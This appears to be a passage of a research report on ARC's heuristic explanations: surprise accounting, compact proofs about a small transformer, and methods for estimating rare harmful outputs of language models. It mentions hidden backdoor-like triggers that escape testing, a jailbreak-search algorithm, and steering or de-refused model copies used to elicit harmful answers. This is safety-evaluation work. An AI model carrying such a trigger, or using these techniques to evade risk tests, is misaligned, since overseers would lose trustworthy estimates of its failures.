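They follow two inputs through the layers and track the correlation between the values that each produces. They scale the weights so that these values neither grow nor shrink with depth. In a very wide network, each layer then changes the correlation by a fixed formula that depends only on the non-linear rule σ. If the correlation is 0 before a layer, after it the correlation is

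(average of σ(z))² / (average of σ(z)²),

where z is a standard normal variable. It stays at 0 only if σ averages zero.

The rule ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has an average of about 0.40. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of about 0.32 after one such layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added, so different inputs end up with nearly the same output. The S-shaped rule tanh has an average of zero, so correlations shrink toward 0 and the outputs become nearly independent. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU has the same effect. Dunbar and Aaronson show that, for non-linear rules in general, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the average is zero. Their derivation uses an approximation for wide networks.

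They then state a conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. They are "agnostic" about whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, though, the property does not seem rare enough. There are 2^n inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^−n. We would therefore expect one such input on average, and if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have none. No verifier can accept an explanation for every network with this property and also reject 99% of random networks. Restricting the property to half of the outputs would fix this, because we would then expect 2^(n/2) inputs that make all of those outputs negative, and having none would be an outrageous coincidence.

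Dunbar and Aaronson also point out that, for networks of practical width, the known bound on the dependence between outputs is only polynomially small. A calculation that multiplies 2^n probabilities needs a tighter bound, like the exponentially small one that Gay and colleagues proved for random reversible circuits in 2025. The work so far gives a baseline for what to expect from networks by chance, but it is not evidence that the coincidences have explanations.

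### Attempts to settle the conjecture

The claim has been proved in one simpler setting. According to a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC first considered random graphs with far more triangles than expected. Every such graph has a short explanation of why it is unusual, which a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of edges. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be informative and moved on to circuits.

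ARC also experimented with small reversible circuits. Neyman reports that if you pick a small circuit at random from those with P, you can immediately see why it has P. He adds that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits. Small circuits have little room for reasons that are hard to see, so the result is weak support for the claim that every surprising fact has an explanation.

A later post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, in which the verifier wrongly accepts fewer circuits than the original 1%. This could count against the conjecture, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. If the error could shrink fast enough with little extra computation, the verifier would make no mistakes and NP would equal coNP. But the extra assumption is unproven,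 and the discussion of the post did not settle whether it is plausible.

Others expect the principle to fail. The blog post *refuting NCP* argues that it holds for many "squishy", roughly compressible systems for "dumb reasons", but not in general. In the discussion under Neyman's post, ARC's side concedes that many theoretical computer scientists think the circuit conjecture is false.

### Doubts from mathematics

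David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the principle dubious for mathematics in general, though not absurd. He and his colleagues went through many famous theorems and conjectures. For nearly all of them, including the twin prime conjecture, they could find a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. He was less sure about some, including Euler's result that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals π²/6. Nobody has a formal language for all such arguments, so they could only judge informally whether an explanation was about as simple as the statement.

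His most worrying case is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of 4, but the presumption of independence suggests that large ones should not exist. Two random rows of even length n agree in exactly half of their places with probability about 0.8/√n. Treating the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rows as independent therefore gives a tiny expected number of such matrices when n is large. Known constructions explain why they exist for many sizes, but ARC could not find a simple argument that covers every multiple of 4. ARC thinks that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation.

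A commenter under *A computational no-coincidence principle* objects more generally that every formal system has theorems whose shortest proofs are extremely long relative to their statements. The commenter adds that many facts about simple programs, such as whether one ever halts, may have no explanation shorter than running the program. ARC answers that a reason need not be a proof and that most of these facts are not surprising enough to need a reason. The commenter replies that any formal system of heuristic arguments will also have blind spots. Neither side can settle the matter without such a system to examine.

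### Whether anything could refute the principle

The Alignment Research Center accepts that heuristic arguments sometimes fail, but maintains in its 2026 account that a more sophisticated argument would explain each failure. This has often been true, as with the equation a^3 + b^3 = c^3. But then no failed estimate can count against the principle, because one can always say that the right argument is still missing.

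The circuit conjecture is more precise but hard to refute. It does not fix how long a "polynomial" explanation may be, so only an infinite family of circuits could be a counterexample. Another commenter notes that a proof that every circuit in such a family has P would itself be a short explanation for all of them. Neyman replies that someone could still refute the conjecture indirectly, by showing that every verifier misses some circuit with P, without identifying which one. He also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance.

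ARC's answer is to test specific cases. In a fully defined setting, such as a network that plays chess against a fixed opponent, ARC now expects to explain everything, including how much losing the queen lowers the network's chance of winning. An estimate based on the explanation should be more accurate than one from playing out games. If ARC failed there, it could not excuse the failure by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity that the network learned from data. ARC admits that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which structure has to correct an estimate, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Neyman wrote that if the circuit conjecture proved false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

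These tests provide evidence about the research programme, but less about the principle itself. Finding an explanation shows only that one network has one, failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, and ARC has not said how many failures would be too many. This matters less for assuring a single model, because a developer needs an explanation of one network and not of every mathematical fact. The harder problem is that researchers can check an estimate only where they can get the right answer some other way, usually by sampling. Sampling and the estimator would both miss a rare failure that had no explanation, and only the principle gives a reason to think no such failures exist.

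## Measuring the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting

Even if every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation, an algorithm that searches for explanations needs a way to tell a good one from a bad one. Hilton proposed a measure called surprise accounting in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It asks how surprising a behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and it also charges for what the explanation takes for granted:

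total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding two surprises, and a lower total is better. The first is the surprise of the explanation, which counts the claims about the network that it includes without a reason. The second is the surprise given the explanation, which measures how unlikely the behaviour would be if those claims were all we knew.

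### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs and combine them in pairs, using four gates, then two, then one. A last gate joins the two halves. Some wires carry a NOT gate. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the probability that all of them are TRUE is 2^−256, which corresponds to 256 bits of surprise.

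A simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. The explanation has 1 bit of surprise itself, because the gate could have been an AND. It reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a matching wire in the bottom half, for a total of 15 pairs. In the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Matching gates in the first layer therefore receive opposite inputs, with a correlation of −1. If one of these gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are opposite too. If both are the same type, the correlation disappears on average, because two ANDs are never both TRUE and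 two ORs are both TRUE half the time, which averages to the 1/4 expected from independent bits. This explanation leaves out the gate types, so the correlation halves with each layer and is −1/8 at the last gate. That raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The 15 claims add 15 bits to the total surprise and remove slightly more than that.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "a AND b" is "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)", so the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

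| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, negating a copy of it and joining the two with an OR. About one in eight million random circuits of this shape (1 in 2^23) fits all 23 claims. He suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

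A weaker claim about the gates lowers the total slightly. For each pair of matching gates, three of the four combinations of AND and OR still guarantee that the circuit outputs TRUE. The exception is two ANDs, or two ORs if an odd number of NOT gates lies between them and the last gate. Ruling out one combination in four takes log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, while the full pattern takes 1 bit per pair. This reduces the total for the circuit from 23 bits to about 19 across the seven pairs. Hilton's construction was more selective than it needed to be, so the amount of selection is only an upper limit on the best total.

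### Why a shorter total is better

Let P(e) be the fraction of random circuits that fit an explanation e, and let P(f | e) be the estimated probability of the fact f among those circuits. The total surprise is then

log₂(1/P(e)) + log₂(1/P(f | e)) = log₂( 1 / (P(e) × P(f | e)) ).

The product P(e) × P(f | e) is the probability that a random circuit both fits the explanation and shows the behaviour. The explanation with the lowest total surprise therefore describes the most likely way for the behaviour to arise. For example, a circuit that always outputs TRUE is far more likely to have two mirrored halves than to have produced all 256 outputs by chance.

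Statisticians use the same trade-off to choose between models of a dataset. Under the minimum description length principle, they choose the model that minimises the total bits needed to state the model and record what it fails to predict. ARC compares surprise accounting to the Bayesian information criterion, a similar rule that penalises each adjustable parameter. Under all of these methods, an extra claim is worth making only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. For example, an explanation that lists the circuit's 256 outputs takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so it is no better than no explanation. But for a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation available.

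Surprise accounting is used to explain why a given circuit behaves as it does, while minimum description length is used to choose a model of the data. Hilton points out that for the 256 outputs, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That is the simplest model of the data, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit produces those outputs.

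### Proofs about a small transformer

Proofs similarly trade off length against the strength of what they prove, but the two have no common unit. In work funded by ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured both on a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The model receives k whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It gives each number a weight, called attention, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. Nearly all the attention therefore goes to the largest number, which the model copies to its output.

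Each proof consists of a computation that turns the model's weights into a number and a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the arithmetic operations in the computation. They used several methods:

- The brute-force proof runs the model on every possible list. For k = 4 there are about 17 million.
- The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Any other list has several such lists of the same length that use only its own numbers and keep its largest and last ones. If the model is right on all of these, it is right on the original list too.
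- Sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all these triples. They consider parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each.
- The quadratic proofs are sub-cubic proofs that also replace some of the model's matrices with simpler ones and bound the resulting error without multiplying the matrices out.

| Proof | Operations, k = 4 | Proved accuracy, k = 4 | Operations, k = 10 | Proved accuracy, k = 10 |
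|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^86 | too long to run |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^28 | 91.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^23 | 67.4% |
| Quadratic | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^22 | 39.0% |

The accuracies are averages over 151 trained models. For k = 10, the true average is about 99.9%, estimated by sampling. For k = 4, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With lists of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof guarantees 88% accuracy in under two minutes. Understanding how the model works makes proofs much shorter, but the shortest proofs are also the weakest, even though they use the most detailed understanding of the model.

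### An estimate for the same task

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, estimated the accuracy of a model for lists of ten numbers instead of bounding it. His method roughly follows the structure of the cubic proof, but approximates the errors that the proof bounds.

The method considers each possible value of the largest number in the list separately. For every intermediate quantity in the model, it keeps a rough distribution of ten equally likely bins, each represented by its average. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, computes the result for all 100 pairs of bins, sorts the results and groups them into ten new bins. It repeats this from the attention to the output, then averages over the possible largest numbers. With a single bin, this would be mean propagation. The calculation takes about three seconds.

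Wu's estimate was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. The cubic proof guarantees only 91.4% for models of this size. Wu's estimate is not strictly comparable with that guarantee, because Wu left out lists with repeated numbers and measured the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

The agreement is less impressive for the model's wrong answers. The model gives them a probability of about 0.00010 on average, and Wu's estimate of 0.00008 is about a fifth too low. He also made 100 damaged models by adding random noise to every weight, and for these the estimates of accuracy were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. In both cases the estimates make the models look better than they are, which can't happen with a proven lower bound on accuracy.

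### Why bounding errors loses so much

The model's attention depends on a table of scores, which is the product of four matrices. Nearly all of this table is explained by one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this pattern's strength (its singular value) is about 7,440, and the next strongest pattern's is less than 15.

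A short proof avoids multiplying the matrices out by separating the main patterns from each matrix and bounding the effect of the remainders, which look like noise. The actual product of the remainders changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85, but three ways of bounding this effect without multiplying the matrices out give 43, 97 and 2,732. The largest bound is useless because it would allow the noise to outweigh the pattern.

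The bounds are so loose because a proof has to cover the case where all the errors push in the same direction. Suppose we add up 100 errors, each either 1 or −1. In the worst case they add up to 100, but if they are independent, the sum is typically about 10 in either direction and averages zero. We get a heuristic estimate of zero by presuming independence. A proof would have to show that the errors have no hidden relation, and it is hard to prove that structure is absent, as with the digits of π. ARC therefore considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term.

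The remainders may not be pure noise, though. In a later discussion, a member of the team behind the proofs reported that the bound was about four standard deviations worse for the actual remainders than for random noise put in their place. Very preliminary results on another small task suggested that there are few cases where the remainder has no structure but nobody can prove it. If that is true of larger networks, presuming independence will help less often than ARC hopes, and explanations will have to describe much of the apparent noise.

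An estimate also provides much less certainty than a bound. The proofs hold no matter how the parts of the model interact, except for rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues left for later work. Their method can also bound the accuracy for any distribution over the allowed lists, including one chosen by an adversary. Wu's estimate applies to one distribution and comes with no limit on its error. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make such estimates robust, but it has no agreed standard for how thorough the search must be.

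### Problems with counting bits

Surprise accounting was meant to help with this, but Wu had not worked out the total surprise of his own estimator. He thought it should be no more than roughly the number of parameters in the model, about 8,500, since training could adjust only these to produce the behaviour. He strongly suspected that his explanation exceeded this limit. To reduce the surprise, he considered letting the explanation predict the distribution of a quantity and then counting only how far the corrected distribution differs from the prediction. He was not sure that this would be enough.

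ARC describes the surprise of an explanation both as the number of times the explanation "just 'worked out' for no apparent reason" and as the number of its free parameters. A reader suggested counting how many things have to be true of the circuit for the explanation to fit it. Hilton agreed that this was clearer for the circuit, but wanted to avoid counting claims twice when they follow from one another.

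Every such count depends on a reference class, the set of circuits or networks that we might have had instead. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit only because Hilton assumed that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With three equally likely types of gate, it would add about 1.6 bits. He conceded that the choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary, which was one obstacle to making surprise accounting formal. He also wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or use subjective ones that match no exact probability distribution. We could compare a trained network with networks that have random weights or with others that training might have produced, and the same explanation could have a different total in each case. The Alignment Research Center called surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details".

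Surprise accounting is also hard to apply in practice because we usually don't know the fact we want to explain. In the circuit example, somebody had checked all 256 inputs, but we can't check that a language model never does something catastrophic, so it is unclear what the explanation should explain.

Hilton replies that we can start from a claim that sampling might support, such as that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses. We would look for the best explanation of that claim and then use it to calculate how likely the misbehaviour really is. He thinks that if we knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it would then show that the circuit outputs TRUE on all of them. It does still beat the other explanations in his example. For this weaker fact, the total without any explanation falls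 from 256 bits to about 241, and the total for the OR gate alone falls from 107 to about 95, both still far above 23.

This works because the same structure accounts for both the common outputs and the rare ones. Suppose instead that a model behaves well for an ordinary reason but has a hidden trigger that never came up in the tests. Describing the trigger adds bits to the explanation without making the samples any less surprising, so the explanation with the lowest total surprise would leave it out.

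Another proposal of Hilton's, which might help, is to find the best explanation of the model's average performance in training and then adjust it with an objective that concentrates on the rare behaviour in question. This requires deciding how many bits to use on behaviour that hardly affects average performance. Building the explanation alongside training, as ARC plans, might also help it account for how training could have produced a trigger.

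### What the measure is still for

ARC now tests its methods by comparing them with random sampling. This comparison rewards accuracy and speed, so it can reward a method that explains nothing new. One entry in the *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026* improved its score by a factor of 1.5 by reorganising its arithmetic, with practically no change in its error. Surprise accounting would count both versions as the same explanation.

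Surprise accounting could still guide the search for explanations. In the 2024 plan, an algorithm starts with a generic explanation that has many adjustable parameters and changes them step by step to reduce the total surprise, much as training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors. ARC would first need a definition of surprise that a program can compute. Hilton said in 2024 that ARC was already considering other objectives for events too rare to sample.

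## Estimating the probability of rare outputs in language models

ARC's first empirical paper, by Wu and Hilton, deals with events too rare to sample. The task generalises the question posed with the catastrophe detector, which is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

where M is the model, D is the input distribution and C can now be any yes-or-no property of the output that a program can check.

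### How structure helps and how a small correlation hurts

The detector described earlier fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, so it fires with probability 10^-18. A million runs per condition give only a rough estimate of this probability, because each condition turns up about once. A hundred million runs per condition would reduce the error in each rate to about 10%, which is still billions of times fewer runs than direct sampling would need.

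Suppose that one input in a billion has a feature that triggers all three conditions together. The rate of each condition rises from 1 to 1.001 in a million, which nobody would notice in three million runs, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.001. Yet the probability of a catastrophe is now about 10^-9, a billion times the estimate of 10^-18. For that estimate to be right to within a factor of two, no more than about one input in 10^18 can have such a feature. Measured correlations can't establish this, so the claim of independence has to come from an understanding of the network.

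Multiplying conditional probabilities avoids the assumption. We can measure how often condition 1 holds, how often condition 2 holds among the inputs that satisfy condition 1, and how often condition 3 holds among the inputs that satisfy both. In the example with the shared feature, these frequencies are one in a million, about one in a thousand and nearly one, and their product is the correct 10^-9. It is difficult, however, to produce enough inputs that satisfy condition 1 without drawing millions and discarding nearly all of them.

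Wu and Hilton compared two methods that search for the rare inputs with two that extrapolate from ordinary ones. They tested the methods on small language models that read a string of tokens (words or word fragments) and give each possible next token a score, or logit. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Each method estimates Pr[M(x) = t], the probability that the model M outputs a chosen target token t on a random input x.

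### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which the target output is more common, and gives each input a weight to correct for the change. Write D(x) and Q(x) for the probability of the input x under each distribution. Then

Pr[M(x) = t] = the average of D(x)/Q(x) × [M(x) = t], with x drawn from Q,

where the last bracket is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 if it doesn't. For example, suppose that one input in a million triggers the target, and that Q makes each of these inputs 10,000 times as likely. Of 1,000 inputs drawn from Q, about ten trigger the target. Each of them has a weight of 1/10,000, so the average over the 1,000 inputs is one in a million, as it should be. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million inputs to find ten that trigger the target.

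The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every triggering input, but a single estimate can be far off if Q is poorly chosen. If Q makes half of the triggering inputs 10,000 times more likely and the other half 10,000 times less likely, 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss the less likely half, and the estimate will be about half the true value. If the draws contain no triggering input, the estimate is zero.

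Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each token at each position separately:

1. Draw some inputs from the current Q.
2. For each position and each possible token, use the gradient of the target's logit to estimate how much that logit would rise if the token stood in that position. The average over the inputs is the token's score, s.
3. Multiply the token's original probability by e^(s/T), where T is a constant that sets how strong the adjustment is, and rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1.
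4. The scores depend on Q and Q depends on the scores, so repeat these steps, then draw inputs from Q and weight them as above.

With T = 1, if one token scores 2.3 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases tenfold. But separate scores can't represent a preference for combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, there is no reason to give any individual token a higher score.

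Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input by the target's logit, L(x), and makes Q(x) proportional to D(x) × e^(L(x)/T). Sampling from Q directly is infeasible because it would require summing this quantity over all possible inputs, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs. Each step picks a random position and proposes a new token there, favoring tokens that the gradient suggests will raise the target's logit. A standard rule then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to Q(x). Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

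### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on random inputs, fits a distribution to some of the model's activations, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output the target. Wu and Hilton call the method "non-constructive" because it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the target.

The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), serves as a baseline. For each input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit, which is zero if the model outputs the target and negative otherwise. GLD treats these differences as normally distributed, estimates their mean and standard deviation, and calculates the probability of reaching zero. (Wu and Hilton use a slightly different formula that is close to this in the tail.) The estimate depends heavily on the fit. With a mean of −12 and a standard deviation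 of 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean and the probability is about 10^-9. Increasing the standard deviation to 2.4 puts zero only five standard deviations above the mean and makes the probability about 300 times higher.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses the activations just before the model computes its logits:

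1. Run the model on n random inputs and record this list of activations for each.
2. Whiten the activations, which means changing coordinates so that all directions have the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that makes the model output the target, and take its direction.
4. Split each activation vector into a part a along this direction and a part b made up of everything else.
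5. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input, which gives n² artificial activation vectors, and count the fraction that make the model output the target.

Suppose that the target requires an unusual a and an unusual b, and that each occurs once in 30,000 inputs. If they are independent, they occur together once in 900 million inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about two of each but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every a in the sample with every b gives about 4.3 billion pairs, of which about five should produce the target. By sorting the values of a, a program can count the pairs that produce the target in time roughly proportional to the sample size n, without checking every pair.

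QLD relies on the rarity being split fairly evenly between a and b. If nearly all the rarity comes from a, the sample is unlikely to contain a suitable a. The method also assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening only ensures that they are uncorrelated. For example, if z is a standard normal variable, then z and z² are uncorrelated even though z determines z².

### The experiment

Wu and Hilton tested the four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Each has 512 activations per position in a layer and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python tokens ending in a colon, random English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. The token at each position was independent of the others, so the inputs looked little like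 real text. ITGIS needs this independence and MHIS was easier to program with it, but GLD and QLD would work without it.

Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution to obtain the true probabilities. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method was allowed about 2^16 (some 65,000) runs of the model. In that many random inputs, the most common targets would appear 0.7 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

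They measured error with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact, and it depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so being wrong by a given factor counts as much at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. The loss is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and about 6.7 for one ten times too low, which suits a safety test because underestimating a risk is more dangerous. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it, choosing the constants a, b and c to minimise the loss. After this adjustment, a method that always returns zero scores as well as the best constant guess, and they treated that as the score of ordinary sampling.

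Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD barely improved on the best constant guess. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because linear approximations work less well as models grow and combinations of tokens matter more. The results varied a lot between distributions. Giving QLD more samples helped only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to its assumption of independence.

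### Whether this counts against ARC's approach

David Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the paper, considers the outcome a negative result for ARC's agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He doesn't think a first experiment settles anything, but he objects to counting the paper as evidence in ARC's favour.

In the accompanying blog post, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton accept the ranking but remain more interested in activation extrapolation, mainly because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour, as with a hash function. They also want to use the estimates in training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because it requires triggering inputs. Training could lower an activation-based estimate without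 such inputs, by adjusting the weights directly, and this might remove failures that no red team can find.

The experiment could not test this argument. Wu and Hilton needed to know the true probabilities, so they could only use targets that had appeared among 4.3 billion random inputs, which excluded behaviours that are infeasible to find. The comparison also favoured activation extrapolation in one respect, because they didn't try more advanced search methods such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which they say might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS.

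Hilton argued in a 2025 talk that methods which examine a model's internals are more promising than those that treat it as a black box. The paper's ranking of methods is little evidence for or against this, because ITGIS and MHIS also use the model's internals, through gradients. More importantly, QLD and GLD are not mechanistic estimates, since they use the weights only for the last step from activations to logits and learn everything else about the model from samples. QLD presumes that a and b are independent, though nobody has looked for a reason they might not be. Its worse performance is therefore evidence against presuming independence with no explanation to correct it, but little evidence about estimators that use a good explanation. Matolcsi is still right that the paper doesn't support ARC's ideas, since it contains no such estimator.

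### A second test on the same models

The ranking itself turns out to depend on how one measures error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton's adjustment requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They propose a loss that needs no adjustment because it stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

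the integral of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α from t = q to t = p,

multiplied by a power of q so that rare targets count about as much as common ones. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. The constant α determines how the loss treats errors in each direction. At α = 1.5, overestimating by some factor costs about as much as underestimating by it, and a higher α makes underestimates more costly. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

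They also tested a new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which multiplies conditional probabilities. It starts with many activation vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations. Each vector's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so a positive score means that the model would output the target. Each round, the method sets a threshold, replaces the vectors that score below it with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below the threshold. The threshold rises each round until it reaches zero, and the estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If a tenth survive each time, nine rounds can reach 10^-9. ARC had pointed out in 2024 that multilevel splitting could be used for this problem, but the existing version searched through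 inputs rather than activations.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than GA-AMLS, because QLD tends to overestimate and the loss then penalizes underestimates more. This suggests that some of importance sampling's lead in 2024 came from an adjustment that would be impossible in real use. That makes the result look less negative for activation extrapolation than it did to Matolcsi, although GA-AMLS is no closer to a mechanistic estimate than QLD.

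The errors remain large. For a given method, they vary between targets with a spread of roughly 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten (the upper end is a factor of more than 1,000). Some of the error for the rarest targets comes from the benchmark. A target with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in 2^32 inputs, so the benchmark's estimate of its true probability has a standard error of about 48%.

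GA-AMLS also depends on its starting distribution, which treats the whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a heavier tail than a normal distribution. In tuning, using normal tails instead typically made the loss about five times higher. Even with the heavier tails, the method badly underestimated the probability of some targets on the hexadecimal inputs, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tail. Some of the activations the method finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu regard the estimates as diagnostic evidence that developers should combine with tests on real inputs.

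### Estimating the risk of harmful answers

Developers worry more about long answers and sequences of actions than about single tokens, which a filter could block. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's answer to a fixed query is harmful. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models with safety training, and another model judged the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

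To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, they use importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model. To create this version, they record the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the averages, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model generates text, which makes harmful answers more common. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If the two versions differ too much, a few answers can have very large weights and make the estimate unreliable. They can therefore blend the unsafe version with the original at each token, or use the unsafe version only for the beginning of each answer and the original for the rest.

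The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10^-4. The comparison values came from 10,000 answers per request, so they can't confirm estimates much smaller than 10^-4. An estimate for one request is also weak evidence about similar requests, because rewording a request, even without intending an attack, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

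In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate from it instead of reweighting its answers. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B and a copy altered so that it no longer refuses, weighting the original by α and the copy by 1 − α at each token, and measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request. Once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α increases. They fit a line to the logarithms of the rates they can measure and extend it to α = 1, the original model. For example, if the rate is 1 in 10 at α = 0.6 and 1 in 100 at α = 0.7, the line predicts 1 in 100,000 at α = 1.

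Pernice and Aranguri tested this by taking requests that the original model refused in all 100 attempts and predicting which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Their predictions were as good as those from ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than those from importance sampling. However, this test only measures whether the method ranks requests correctly, and a method can do that while getting every probability wrong by the same factor. The importance sampling in the comparison also used the altered copy without the blending that Angell and colleagues rely on to keep the weights from growing too large. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that they have only observed the straight line and that it may not hold in other settings.

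### Forecasts from samples alone

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to forecast the risk from a large number of different queries before anyone has sent them. They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour in question. These estimates are useful even when no answer in the test is harmful, because they can distinguish a query with a probability of 10^-8 from one with a probability of 10^-4.

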